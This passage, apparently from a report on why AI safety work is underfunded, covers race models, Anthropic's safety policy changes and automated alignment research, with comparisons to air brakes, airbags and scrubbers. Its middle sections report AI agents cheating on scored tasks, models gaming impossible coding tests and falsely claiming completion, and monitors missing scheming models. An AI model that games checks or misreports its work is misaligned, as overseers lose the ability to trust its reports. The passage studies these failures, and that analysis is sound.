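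To estimate the years of life lost, Budish and colleagues compared survival gains between 1973 and 2003. If other cancers had followed the pattern of blood cancers, their five-year survival rates in 2003 would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average. That equals about 1.07 years of life per patient, or 890,000 years for all Americans diagnosed in 2003. Valued at \$100,000 per year of life, the loss is \$89 billion, with a 95% confidence interval from \$7 billion to \$172 billion.

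The 890,000 years measure everything lost through slow trials, including research that even a far-sighted society would have postponed, so they are not an estimate of how much companies underinvest. Comparing private with public trials comes closer to one, and the decline in public trials is about two-thirds as large as the decline in private trials. But that comparison is uncertain because public researchers may have been filling gaps that companies left, or following companies by testing their existing drugs, and because sponsorship data were missing for about half the trials. The study also cannot separate the effect of companies' impatience from that of expiring patents.

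The cancer evidence supports the fourth premise better than most evidence about corporate short-termism does, but it measures long delays. A drug company waits up to 18 years because patients live that long. The wait for a safety technique may be much shorter.

### A surrogate endpoint for AI safety

For a technique whose benefits appear late, a surrogate endpoint would be a measurement researchers can take now that predicts whether the technique will prevent harm in later systems. Anthropic's exercise with a concealed objective is one example. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing oversight methods on research projects that finished after a model's training cutoff, so that researchers know the results but the model cannot have read them.

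Such measures can mislead. Prostate-specific antigen, a protein in the blood, rises with the extent of prostate cancer but does not make the cancer progress, so a drug could lower the protein without helping patients live longer. OpenAI's penalty for writing about cheating likewise removed the writing but left much of the cheating. Infection with the human papillomavirus was a more dependable surrogate in trials of cervical cancer vaccines because the virus causes the disease. The equivalent for AI would be to measure whatever inside a model produces the bad behaviour, which interpretability methods cannot yet do reliably.

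Doctors could check blood counts against how long patients lived, but Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute point out that nobody can safely let a dangerous AI system act freely to find out whether the tests were right. As a partial substitute, researchers could use only what they knew about one generation of models to predict the failures of the next, then see which measures had predicted best. This works for failures that grow gradually, but not for a failure that is already catastrophic when it first appears, because researchers would have no milder version to compare it with.

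Several misleading tests can also look like strong evidence together. Suppose ten tests each have a 50% chance of missing a scheming model. If they are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. But suppose they all rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and none works if that assumption is wrong. If there is a 10% chance that it is wrong, the chance that all ten miss the model is about one in ten, even though each test looks good on its own.

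A poor surrogate could be worse than none, because it would attract money to techniques that do not prevent harm. Developing a good one takes time, and everyone who uses it benefits. The blood pressure and cholesterol measures that helped drug companies develop heart medicines came from the Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded for decades.

### The option to wait

Budish and colleagues leave out the possibility of investing in stages, so they also leave out the value of waiting to learn more. That value can be large for AI safety, since researchers working now have to guess what later systems will be like.

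Suppose a monitoring method costs 40 to develop. It is worth 100 to society if future models still reason in readable text and nothing if they do not, and both outcomes are equally likely. Starting now has an expected gain of 10. A funder who could wait a year and see which kind of model developers build would spend the 40 only if the method was going to work, for an expected gain of 30. This comparison ignores discounting and assumes that a late start still produces the method in time. If the chance of finishing in time is below 60%, starting now is better.

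Later research could also be much cheaper, because AI systems could do a lot of it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a 2025 essay that people should aim to build AI that can safely do alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as people intend) as well as the best human experts. This is no harder than building a safe superintelligence directly, and these AI researchers could do the remaining work much faster than people. Carlsmith thinks this matters most if AI also starts to speed up capability research, because human researchers would be too slow and too few to keep up.

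Carlsmith's argument supports spending money now to make the handover safe. It does not justify a developer spending nothing and expecting a future model to solve every problem.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well AI can already do some of this work. They gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to fix, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and sent the model to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read and build on one another's results.

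The score was the percentage of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result that training closed. A model that went from 40% to 85% on a benchmark, for example, closed 75% of the gap. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the scoring combined them so that a method earned nothing unless it improved every one. The rules disqualified methods that copied a stronger model's behaviour, used benchmark data, or clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

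According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' methods surpassed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about \$4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned \$150 an hour. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

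On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human ideas closed 20%, but the human researchers had a much harder job. Each submitted one idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky results. Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human one. Chen and colleagues do not treat these results as a direct comparison. They suggest that agents could search through many methods and people could then refine the promising ones.

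They also tested a case closer to what advocates of waiting have in mind, where a weaker model helps make a stronger one safe. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap on automated audits, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the audits covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so the two versions may differ a great deal in other ways.

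A monitoring model found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, and none of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might do better. They did not test whether the improvements survive extended further training on other tasks, and they acknowledge that researchers at leading developers might have produced stronger ideas.

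The study provides the least evidence about the techniques that most need early funding. Chen and colleagues chose ten faults that have public benchmarks and contrasted them with scalable oversight, where success is hard to measure. Many of the ten, such as flattery, prompt injection and inventing facts, already annoy customers.

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), examined a problem closer to those whose solutions help only at high capability. Its agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and Anthropic reports that they outperformed human researchers. But people had already chosen the measure of success that the agents tried to improve. Finding a measure that predicts how a far more capable system will behave is a large part of the unsolved problem.

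### Who checks the automated research

The main difficulty with leaving safety research to later AI systems is checking their work. Experts can agree on whether a program runs or a proof is valid, but they are much less reliable at judging whether a set of experiments shows that the next model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI systems would make mistakes on such questions even without trying to sabotage the work, and that people would often miss those mistakes.

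One reason is that training on human approval removes only the errors people notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for, because no person would make them. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that lets the model recognize it is being tested. Copies of the same model are likely to share their mistakes, and they can produce far more research than people have time to read.

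Current models already give some cause for concern. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that in 29% of cases GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. People caught those failures because coding tasks are fairly easy to check.

In most sciences, researchers can find their mistakes through later experiments, but in alignment research that experiment might be the release of a dangerous system. Anyone who plans to have AI develop scalable oversight later may therefore already need good oversight to know whether the AI has succeeded.

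Carlsmith is more hopeful about breaking the circle. He would begin with safety research that people can check by experiment, have AI do much of it, and use the results to improve oversight and interpretability, which would then help people judge the more theoretical work. The disagreement is largely about whether methods that succeed on checkable problems will also succeed on the more theoretical ones, and no one has yet shown that they will. Either way, the early stages need to begin before anyone relies on the later ones.

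### Ten steps in five years

Some research also takes a long time however many AI systems work on it. Thousands of agents can look for jailbreaks at the same time, but a theory of how models form aims may require building one account, finding where it fails, and then building the next. Experiments can be slow as well. Chen and colleagues note that some faults may appear only when an agent works for days, so researchers need many long runs to study them. They worry that this will make safety improve more slowly than capability.

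Suppose a technique takes ten steps, each of which depends on the one before, and people will need it at the end of five years. Researchers can complete two steps a year for the first four years and, with AI's help, five in the fifth. If they start now, they will finish eight steps in the first four years and the last two in year five, with several months to spare. If they wait until year five, they will complete only five steps, and doubling the budget will not help because the steps must be done in order.

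They do not have to start today. They would finish just in time if they completed five steps before year five begins, and five steps take two and a half years. They could therefore spend the first eighteen months on something else, or on learning which ten steps to take.

That slack depends on the forecast. If the fast year and the deadline both come a year early, a team that started at once will have time for eleven steps and will still finish, but a team that waited eighteen months will have time for only eight of the ten. But if the ten steps were independent, ten teams could do one each in about ten weeks during the fast year, and waiting would do no harm.

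The period of fast AI-driven safety research may last less than a year. AI that is good at safety research will probably be good at capability research too, and competition may push developers to use it for capability research first. Carlsmith sees a serious risk that safety work will fail for lack of time, computing power or staff, even with AI researchers as good as the best human ones, so he still wants developers to be able to slow capability development.

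### Telling an efficient lag from a failure

It is efficient to postpone work that is quick to finish, that people already know how to check, and that depends on details of systems nobody has built. Fixing a future model's particular jailbreaks is a good example, because researchers cannot know in advance what the jailbreaks will be, and the Anthropic study suggests that agents could fix many of them within days. The remaining steps should still fit into the available time if capability arrives earlier than expected.

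A lag in investment is a failure when the remaining time is too short for the necessary steps, or when people would need the postponed work to trust later research. The second condition seems to apply to much of scalable oversight and to the slow work of learning which present measurements predict later behaviour. Postponing this work reduces the value of everything AI might do afterwards.

Both kinds of lag appear in a developer's accounts as low spending on a technique. A developer with good reasons to wait should already be paying for the necessary first steps, which may need only a small team. It should also be able to say what evidence would lead it to start the rest and how much computing power it would then commit. If it can do neither, the more likely explanation is that it expects to capture too little of the benefit to justify funding the technique at any date.

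## How incentives for safety and capability work differ inside a developer

A developer decides much of its safety investment when it allocates computing power. The same chips can serve customers, train stronger models or run safety experiments, so an hour spent on one use is unavailable for the other two. Staff time involves the same tradeoff, since an engineer who can speed up training can often build safety monitors too.

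In November 2026 Anthropic shifted resources towards safety work. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from teams that train models or run them for customers, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

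A chief executive can order a change like that. Usually, though, teams compete for people and chips by showing results, and the results of safety work are much harder to show.

### Feedback and credit

A capability team can compare a new model's test scores with the old model's on the day training ends, and sales figures follow soon after release. People outside the team understand both.

The best outcome of safety work is that nothing goes wrong, so a year without incidents gives a manager, like a buyer, little evidence that the work helped. For example, a manager might think it equally likely that a new monitor has halved the yearly chance of a serious incident, from 10% to 5%, and that it has done nothing. After a year without an incident, the manager should be only 51% confident that the monitor works. A single incident would have cut that confidence to 33%, so the team that built the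 monitor has far more to lose from an incident than to gain from a year without one.

Safety teams can get quicker feedback by doing work they can count. For example, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Such a count is easy to report, but it does not measure how many serious problems remain.

Capability researchers also get credit more easily than safety researchers. A new model has a launch date and brings in revenue, and everyone knows who trained it. When safety work prevents an accident, there is no event to point to, and a sceptical colleague can always argue that there would have been no accident anyway.

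When a capability project fails, the developer loses some computing time and usually finds out within months. A safety project's failure can go unnoticed until a model misbehaves, perhaps after the people responsible have left. Safety work can also be unwelcome when it succeeds. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier safety policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher capability threshold, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause.

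A developer can improve these incentives by refusing to launch a model until a particular safeguard is ready. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop this kind of policy in 2023 and later led Anthropic's revision of its own. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the first goal of such policies was to make developers work urgently on reducing risk. Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with pushing it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Under such a rule, the people who build the filter share the credit for the launch. But the rule helps only with safeguards that somebody has thought to require, and Anthropic had left the requirements for its most capable future models largely undefined.

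### A race in which each team chooses its own safety

Safety precautions take time as well as money, so another developer may finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem.

Each of $n$ teams has a random level of skill $c$ between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

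A safe success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds safely, a losing team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is its "enmity" towards the rival. At $e = 0$ a team does not care who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's safe success is as bad to it as a disaster.

Start with teams that know nobody's skill, including their own. They all choose the same $s$, and each has a $1/n$ chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of a rival is worth $se$, so the cut gains the team $\varepsilon se/\mu$. It also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which costs $\varepsilon/n$. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

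$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. A larger prize for arriving first means a larger $e$ and therefore less safety. Extra teams lower safety because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to bear the consequences of its own recklessness, while a small cut in safety still raises its chance of winning by the same amount.

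When everyone knows everyone's skill, the most skilled team always wins, but it has to take enough risk to discourage the second team. If the leader is ahead in skill by $\Delta$ and chooses safety level $s$, the second team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$. That is not worth doing if $s - \Delta$ is no more than $s(1-e)$, the value to the second team of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore choose $s = \Delta/e$, up to a maximum of 1, so a larger lead lets it be safer.

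The table shows the chance of disaster when $\mu$ is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas. It includes a middle case in which each team knows only its own skill.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

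More information makes the race more dangerous here because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a stronger reason to cut corners. But when enmity between teams and the importance of skill are both low, it can be safer for every team to know everything than to know only about itself. Adding teams makes a disaster less likely if teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then rarely one of the weak teams that took risks.

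The model treats safety as something a team can choose immediately, and leaves out the years of research needed to make a precaution possible. It is more informative about the alignment tax. A developer in a close race will pay less for any technique that slows it down, so the inventor has a weaker market for it.

### A catastrophe that every racer shares

One might expect developers to slow down if the possible disaster is bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this need not happen. Suppose deploying first is worth $F$, coming second is worth $G$, and a catastrophe with probability $p$ costs each side $D$ whoever deploys. The advantage of going first is

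$$(F - pD) - (G - pD) = F - G$$

so the catastrophe drops out of the decision, however large it is. Developers may then deploy even when they expect to lose by it, in conditions that Tan calls the "suicide region". A larger $D$ makes that region bigger.

The cancellation requires the catastrophe to be equally likely whoever goes first. A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an extra reason to race, and one that thinks its rival is more careful has a reason to hold back. Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two sides can end up cooperating if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the players in that model have not started racing yet, whereas real developers have.

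Tan predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because the prize for winning remains. This prediction looks too strong after OpenAI's training pauses in 2026, although those pauses were short.

### Three developers and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar race numerically. The model runs from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers devotes 5% of its computing power to safety, chooses how much to devote to capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower developer has more of it when it reaches each dangerous level of capability, but also stays at that level longer.

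Let $V$ be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, meaning the monthly risks of catastrophe added together. A racing developer accepts the delay only if

$$V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where $N$ is the number of developers and $r$ is the monthly discount rate. The winner's prize makes up a share $\pi$ of the industry's final value, and $\kappa$ measures how much a month's lead improves a developer's odds of winning it. The first term is $Nr$ because each of the three developers counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The second term is the chance of winning that it gives up by slowing down alone.

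With Gan's numbers, a month of delay is worthwhile for a racing developer only if it reduces the hazard by about 8.3%. Under a common rule that slows all developers together, a reduction of 0.25% is enough because none of them loses ground. The three developers finish the period in 18 months when racing and in 69 months under the common rule that is best for them jointly.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
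|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75.0% |
| All three race, but each must spend 25% on safety | 75% | 53.6% |
| One slows to the common-rule level alone | 0.06%, rivals 35% | 57% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

Spending five times as much on safety helps less than one would hope because developers also speed up, moving chips from customers to capability research. They do the same when safety techniques improve. If safety research became 25% more productive, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 63% at the old speed but only to 66% after developers sped up, which would cancel about a quarter of the benefit.

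These figures are calibrated to a scenario for illustration and are not estimates of what will happen. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan adjusted the strength of the contest until racing developers spent half their computing power on research. The speed of the race is therefore an assumption, and the strength of the contest is calculated from it. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case.

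The best common rule is also extreme, since it almost stops capability research. Gan leaves income from customers out of the developers' objective, so developers lose nothing by taking chips away from customers. A real company that pays its staff out of sales could not do this so freely, so requiring it to spend more on safety might reduce its risk by more than it does in the model.

Gan finds that developers would also slow to the common-rule pace if they all published every capability finding immediately. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' result about information, because publishing findings removes a developer's lead, while knowing its rivals' skill only lets it see how large the lead is. In practice, publication is delayed and reaches foreign rivals, so Gan treats complete openness as an ideal case.

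### The alignment tax at different levels of capability

How much a race harms safety depends on the size of the alignment tax at the time, meaning the extra burden of keeping a system safe. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt has pointed out that this tax varies with the system's capability and may peak in a middle period.

Weak models cannot do much harm, so developers can make them acceptably safe with few extra resources, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. Safety may take more resources at intermediate levels of capability, where models can already do serious damage but people cannot yet trust AI with enough of the work of controlling them. Very capable AI might reduce the resources needed again by doing reliable safety research and checking other systems.

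A developer might be willing to give up at most 10% of a model's usefulness for safety. If safety requires giving up 2% for weak models, 25% in the middle period and 8% later, the developer will stay safe except in the middle period. It could not predict that failure from its good record with weak models. A technique that cut the middle figure to 10% would solve the problem, but the developer would have to fund it while the loss was still 2% and it had no use for the technique.

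Anthropic's experience fits the rising part of this curve. The company says it could put its current safeguards against misuse and theft in place without help from other companies, but may not be able to do so at higher levels of capability. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND on a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND considers the standard impossible to meet at present and expects that meeting it will require help from the national security community.

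No one has yet observed the decline, which depends on people being able to trust safety research done by AI. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is possible, but Carlsmith thinks it is.

### How capability can pay for safety

Some people see safety and capability as complements. They argue that a developer with a lead has time to be careful, that a rich one can hire more safety researchers, and that reliable systems win customers.

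Redwood Research considers a developer that cares about safety but faces pressure to hurry. If faster progress has diminishing returns, such a developer gains less from extra speed as it becomes more powerful, so it will give up more speed for safety. Redwood Research adds that this effect is weaker in practice because advances soon reach rivals through products, new employees and conversation.

The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model also becomes safer as its lead grows. At an enmity of 1, its safety doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 when its lead does the same. But a lead helps only if the developer uses it for safety work, and real leads are short. According to Mathur, Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the leading American developers are in many cases only a few months apart.

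Gan's formula gives a rough estimate of how a delay affects a developer's chance of winning the prize in a race where three developers are level. Waiting six weeks lowers that chance only slightly, from 33% to 31%, while waiting a year lowers it to 17%. These figures assume the same scenario, though, and a developer whose customers can switch to a better model within a day might lose much more.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped at news of the delay. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), citing the Financial Times, puts the rise at 8%. For a company worth about \$1.3 trillion, that is roughly \$100 billion.

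This lends some support to the complements view, but one day's trading in a newly listed share is weak evidence. Part of the work also protects Anthropic's own property. Its restricted computing clusters make it harder to steal its models and research secrets, and shareholders get much of that benefit. They might be less supportive of a six-week delay that protected only people outside the company.

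### Anthropic's revised pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its safety policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would stop if it could not make its next model safe enough, but the revised policy dropped that promise.

Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense with competitors "blazing ahead".

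Anthropic also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. Its tests often did not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. By 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not confidently claim they were safe, but the results did not prove they were dangerous. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. The American government had shown little interest in safety rules, and some safeguards for later models looked impossible for one company to put in place alone.

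The old promise was weaker than many people thought, because a footnote in its second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They note that it kept all its existing safeguards, and they came to see the revision as more honest than leaving in place a promise it would not follow. However, thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that many now expect its safety efforts not to interfere much with its business plans.

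Anthropic still commits to delaying its most capable models if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only while it believes the lead is significant. It also commits to delaying them if all its competitors at that level of capability have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them.

The first commitment closely resembles how the leading team behaves in the race model. Neither commitment covers a close race against careless rivals, where the model predicts the least safety. In cases outside the two commitments, Anthropic promises only to consider a pause seriously.

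In November Anthropic delayed training. It also paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before newly trained models may help develop later ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called the delays costly and said no incident had prompted them. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it.

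Competition has made Anthropic unwilling to promise a pause in advance, but the company has still chosen to take a short one. This makes sense for a company in a race, because it can end a voluntary delay as soon as a rival gets too close. It is less reassuring about what Anthropic will do when waiting would set it back far more than it did in November.

Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals. A minimum would protect safety work in months when capability teams have better results to show. It would also give rivals much less chance to get ahead than a pause would, because capability research could continue.

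### Whether safety organisations drift towards capability work

OpenAI and DeepMind began with the stated aim of making advanced AI safe and beneficial, and both became leading developers that sell products. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns, and Anthropic went public in November 2026. Safe Superintelligence Inc. planned to avoid products altogether but was soon preparing to launch a model. Critics say that safety organisations tend to become capability companies and that almost none move the other way.

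Much of the difference in incentives comes from funding. Training frontier models costs more than donors have been willing to give, and the investors who pay for it expect something to sell. Tan mentions that prominent safety researchers, including members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned from leading developers in 2024 because they thought release dates were taking priority over safety.

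However, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all planned to build powerful AI themselves, so they did not drift into capability work. METR and Redwood Research have studied dangerous AI for years without becoming developers. Their work does not require training frontier models, so they do not need the money to do so. The claim fits organisations that pay for safety research by selling AI much better than it fits safety organisations in general.

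A developer's safety work can also grow while its share of total research shrinks. If a company with 100 researchers, 20 of them working on safety, grows to 4,000 researchers with 200 on safety, the share falls from 20% to 5% while the safety staff grows tenfold. Critics can fairly call this drift, but the company still does far more safety research than before.

Anthropic's transfers in November show that staff can move back towards safety when the company's leaders want them to. Those leaders now also answer to public shareholders. Scripps News reports that the company's valuation reached \$2 trillion on its first day of trading and then settled at around \$1.3 trillion, so anyone who bought at the peak had lost about a third of their money within two weeks. Such shareholders may have accepted a six-week delay, but they could be much less patient with a six-month one.

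## Protective technologies in other industries

Companies in other industries have had to decide whether to pay for protection that earned them little. This section compares five technologies by who suffered the harm each was meant to prevent, whether anyone bought the early versions, who paid for development, how long the technology took to spread, and what sped up or slowed its spread.

### Air brakes

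In the 1860s, brakemen stopped American trains by turning a hand brake on each car. In 1869, George Westinghouse patented a compressed-air brake that the engine driver could work alone. In his later, automatic version, air pressure in a pipe running the length of the train holds the brakes off. When the driver lets air out of the pipe, a valve on each car opens and air from a tank on that car applies the brakes. If the train breaks in two, the air escapes and both halves stop.

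Railroads bought the air brake for passenger trains almost at once. Usselman (1984), in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*, judges that the switch was virtually complete by 1877. The brake made journeys faster and more comfortable as well as safer, which helped sell tickets. Freight trains lagged far behind, and in 1889 less than 8% of freight cars had automatic air brakes, compared with about 92% of passenger cars.

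Accidents on freight trains mostly hurt brakemen. According to a history by ASME, the American mechanical engineers' society, railroad managers believed they were paid to look after passengers and that employees should look after themselves. The managers who bought freight cars also had to expand their fleets on limited budgets, and Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World* describes them choosing cheap cars without the brakes.

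Even a railroad that wanted the brake for freight could not get much from it alone, because railroads constantly exchanged freight cars and the air pipe works only as far back as the first car without one. If 8% of cars have the pipe and a train picks up cars at random, the chance that the first five cars all have it is about three in a million. Crews could improve those odds by putting the equipped cars at the front, but each railroad's return still depended on whether other railroads bought the brake.

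The exceptions support this explanation. Several western railroads adopted the air brake early. They ran over mountains, where stopping a heavy train was hardest, and Usselman notes that common ownership helped them act together. By 1891 the Northern Pacific had air brakes on 75% to 80% of its freight cars, according to historical notes published by Stanford University. The Pennsylvania Railroad bought air brakes for its livestock cars, which carried valuable cargo.

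The brake also needed more engineering before it suited freight trains. On a long train, the front cars braked well before the rear ones, so the rear cars crashed into them. Trials on the Burlington railroad in 1886 and 1887 revealed this problem, and by late 1887 Westinghouse had fixed it with a wider pipe and a new valve. By then his company had been selling passenger brakes for eighteen years, and that income presumably helped pay for the work. The argument's first premise describes this pattern.

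In March 1893, Congress passed *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, usually called the Safety Appliance Act. Its requirements took effect in 1898. Many railroads asked for more time because the depression of the 1890s had left them short of money. American Heritage credits the law with a 60% fall in casualties among trainmen in the year after it passed. That explanation is hard to believe because the railroads still had four years to comply and the depression had reduced traffic.

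Delaying the adoption of air brakes may have made financial sense for the railroads. The economist Albert Fishlow found that air brakes raised productivity much less than steel rails did. Usselman replies that managers at the time did not know this and argued about it among themselves. Neither calculation includes injuries to brakemen as a cost to the railroad.

### Airbags

Airbags protect the people in the car, so their benefit goes to the buyer and the buyer's family. If people are more willing to pay for protection when they receive a larger share of its benefit, airbags should have sold well.

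General Motors started selling airbags in December 1973, on some of its large 1974 models. Car Safety Dance's *The First Airbag* (2017) explains that US rules then required new cars to have an interlock that prevented them from starting until the driver fastened the seat belt, unless the car had protection that worked without the occupants doing anything. Airbag cars were therefore free of the interlock, which drivers hated. They lost this advantage when Congress abolished the interlock rule in October 1974.

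GM had prepared to build 100,000 airbag cars a year but sold about 10,000 in three years. A later study for the government, *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System Marketing*, interviewed dealers and consumers and found fears and doubts that let people dismiss the system as poor value. The study was meant to support the government's own airbag programme, which was some reason to blame the marketing rather than the product. Still, customers could not see the airbag work in a showroom, and the price was not trivial, at about \$200 according to a 1974 newspaper report quoted by MotorBiscuit.

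Regulators first proposed requiring automatic protection in 1969, starting with cars built in 1972, but they postponed the rule repeatedly. Nader, in *Is GM Full of Hot Air?*, complains that GM promised airbags in its large 1982 cars to meet one version of the rule and then withdrew the promise. The Reagan administration cancelled the rule in 1981, the Supreme Court found the cancellation unlawful in 1983, and a new rule phased in automatic protection from the 1987 models. A 1991 law required airbags specifically, in all new cars by the 1998 model year. This was almost thirty years after the first proposal, although airbags already worked in 1973. The US government estimates that airbags saved more than 50,000 lives between 1987 and 2017, according to Drives.Today's *First production car with driver and passenger airbags 1974 Oldsmobile Toronado*.

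Published crash ratings helped get airbags into cars, though probably less than their supporters hope. The US government began publishing frontal crash results in 1979, but for several years afterward carmakers put airbags in very few cars. Side airbags are better evidence that ratings help. An institute funded by American insurers began rating cars on side crashes in 2003, and carmakers made side airbags standard on many models before 2010, when a federal test that in practice required them began to take effect. But carmakers knew the federal test was coming, so the ratings cannot be the only reason.

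Car buyers would have kept almost all the benefit of airbags, but most still refused to pay for them because they could not judge a protection they hoped never to use. This suggests that capturing most of a technology's benefit is not always enough to make people pay for it.

### Sulphur scrubbers

A scrubber sprays a power station's exhaust with water and crushed limestone, which react with the sulphur dioxide and remove most of it. The electricity is the same but costs more. The people who benefit live downwind and may buy their power from somebody else.

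Almost nobody voluntarily installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur from a power station's exhaust. London's Battersea power station washed its exhaust from the 1930s because the government had made this a condition of building it. In the United States, emission limits for new coal-fired stations followed the Clean Air Act of 1970. Rules issued in 1979 required new stations to remove up to 90% of the sulphur, so a company could no longer comply just by burning cleaner coal. A 1990 law then gave older stations tradable permits to emit and let each company choose how to cut its emissions.

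*Control of SO2 emissions from power plants* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2004) compared public research spending with patents, costs and the recollections of experts. Regulation, and even the expectation of it, stimulated invention, while public research money appeared to prompt less. However, using patents to measure invention favours regulation as the explanation, because companies patent what they mean to sell, while a government laboratory may publish a useful result without patenting it. The government also paid for demonstration plants, as the same researchers record in *The Effect of Government Actions on Technological Innovation for SO2 Control* (2001), and helped engineers exchange knowledge through technical conferences.

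As scrubbers spread, existing ones became cheaper to run and new ones cheaper to build. Related work by some of these researchers puts the fall in construction cost at about 11% for each doubling of installed capacity, roughly half the rate for solar cells. It is a little clearer than it was for solar that adoption lowered costs, because power companies installed scrubbers mainly when the law required it, not when they became cheap.

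The form of pollution rules affected what engineers improved. David Popp's *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* shows that scrubber patents peaked before permit trading began. The earlier patents made scrubbers cheaper to run, but Popp finds little evidence that they made scrubbers better at removing pollution. A company that had to remove 90% gained nothing by removing 95%. Once permits had a price, every extra tonne removed was worth money, and patents from the 1990s did improve removal. Similarly, a rule requiring AI developers to use a particular filter might make that filter cheaper without making it catch more than the rule requires.

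### Antibiotics kept in reserve

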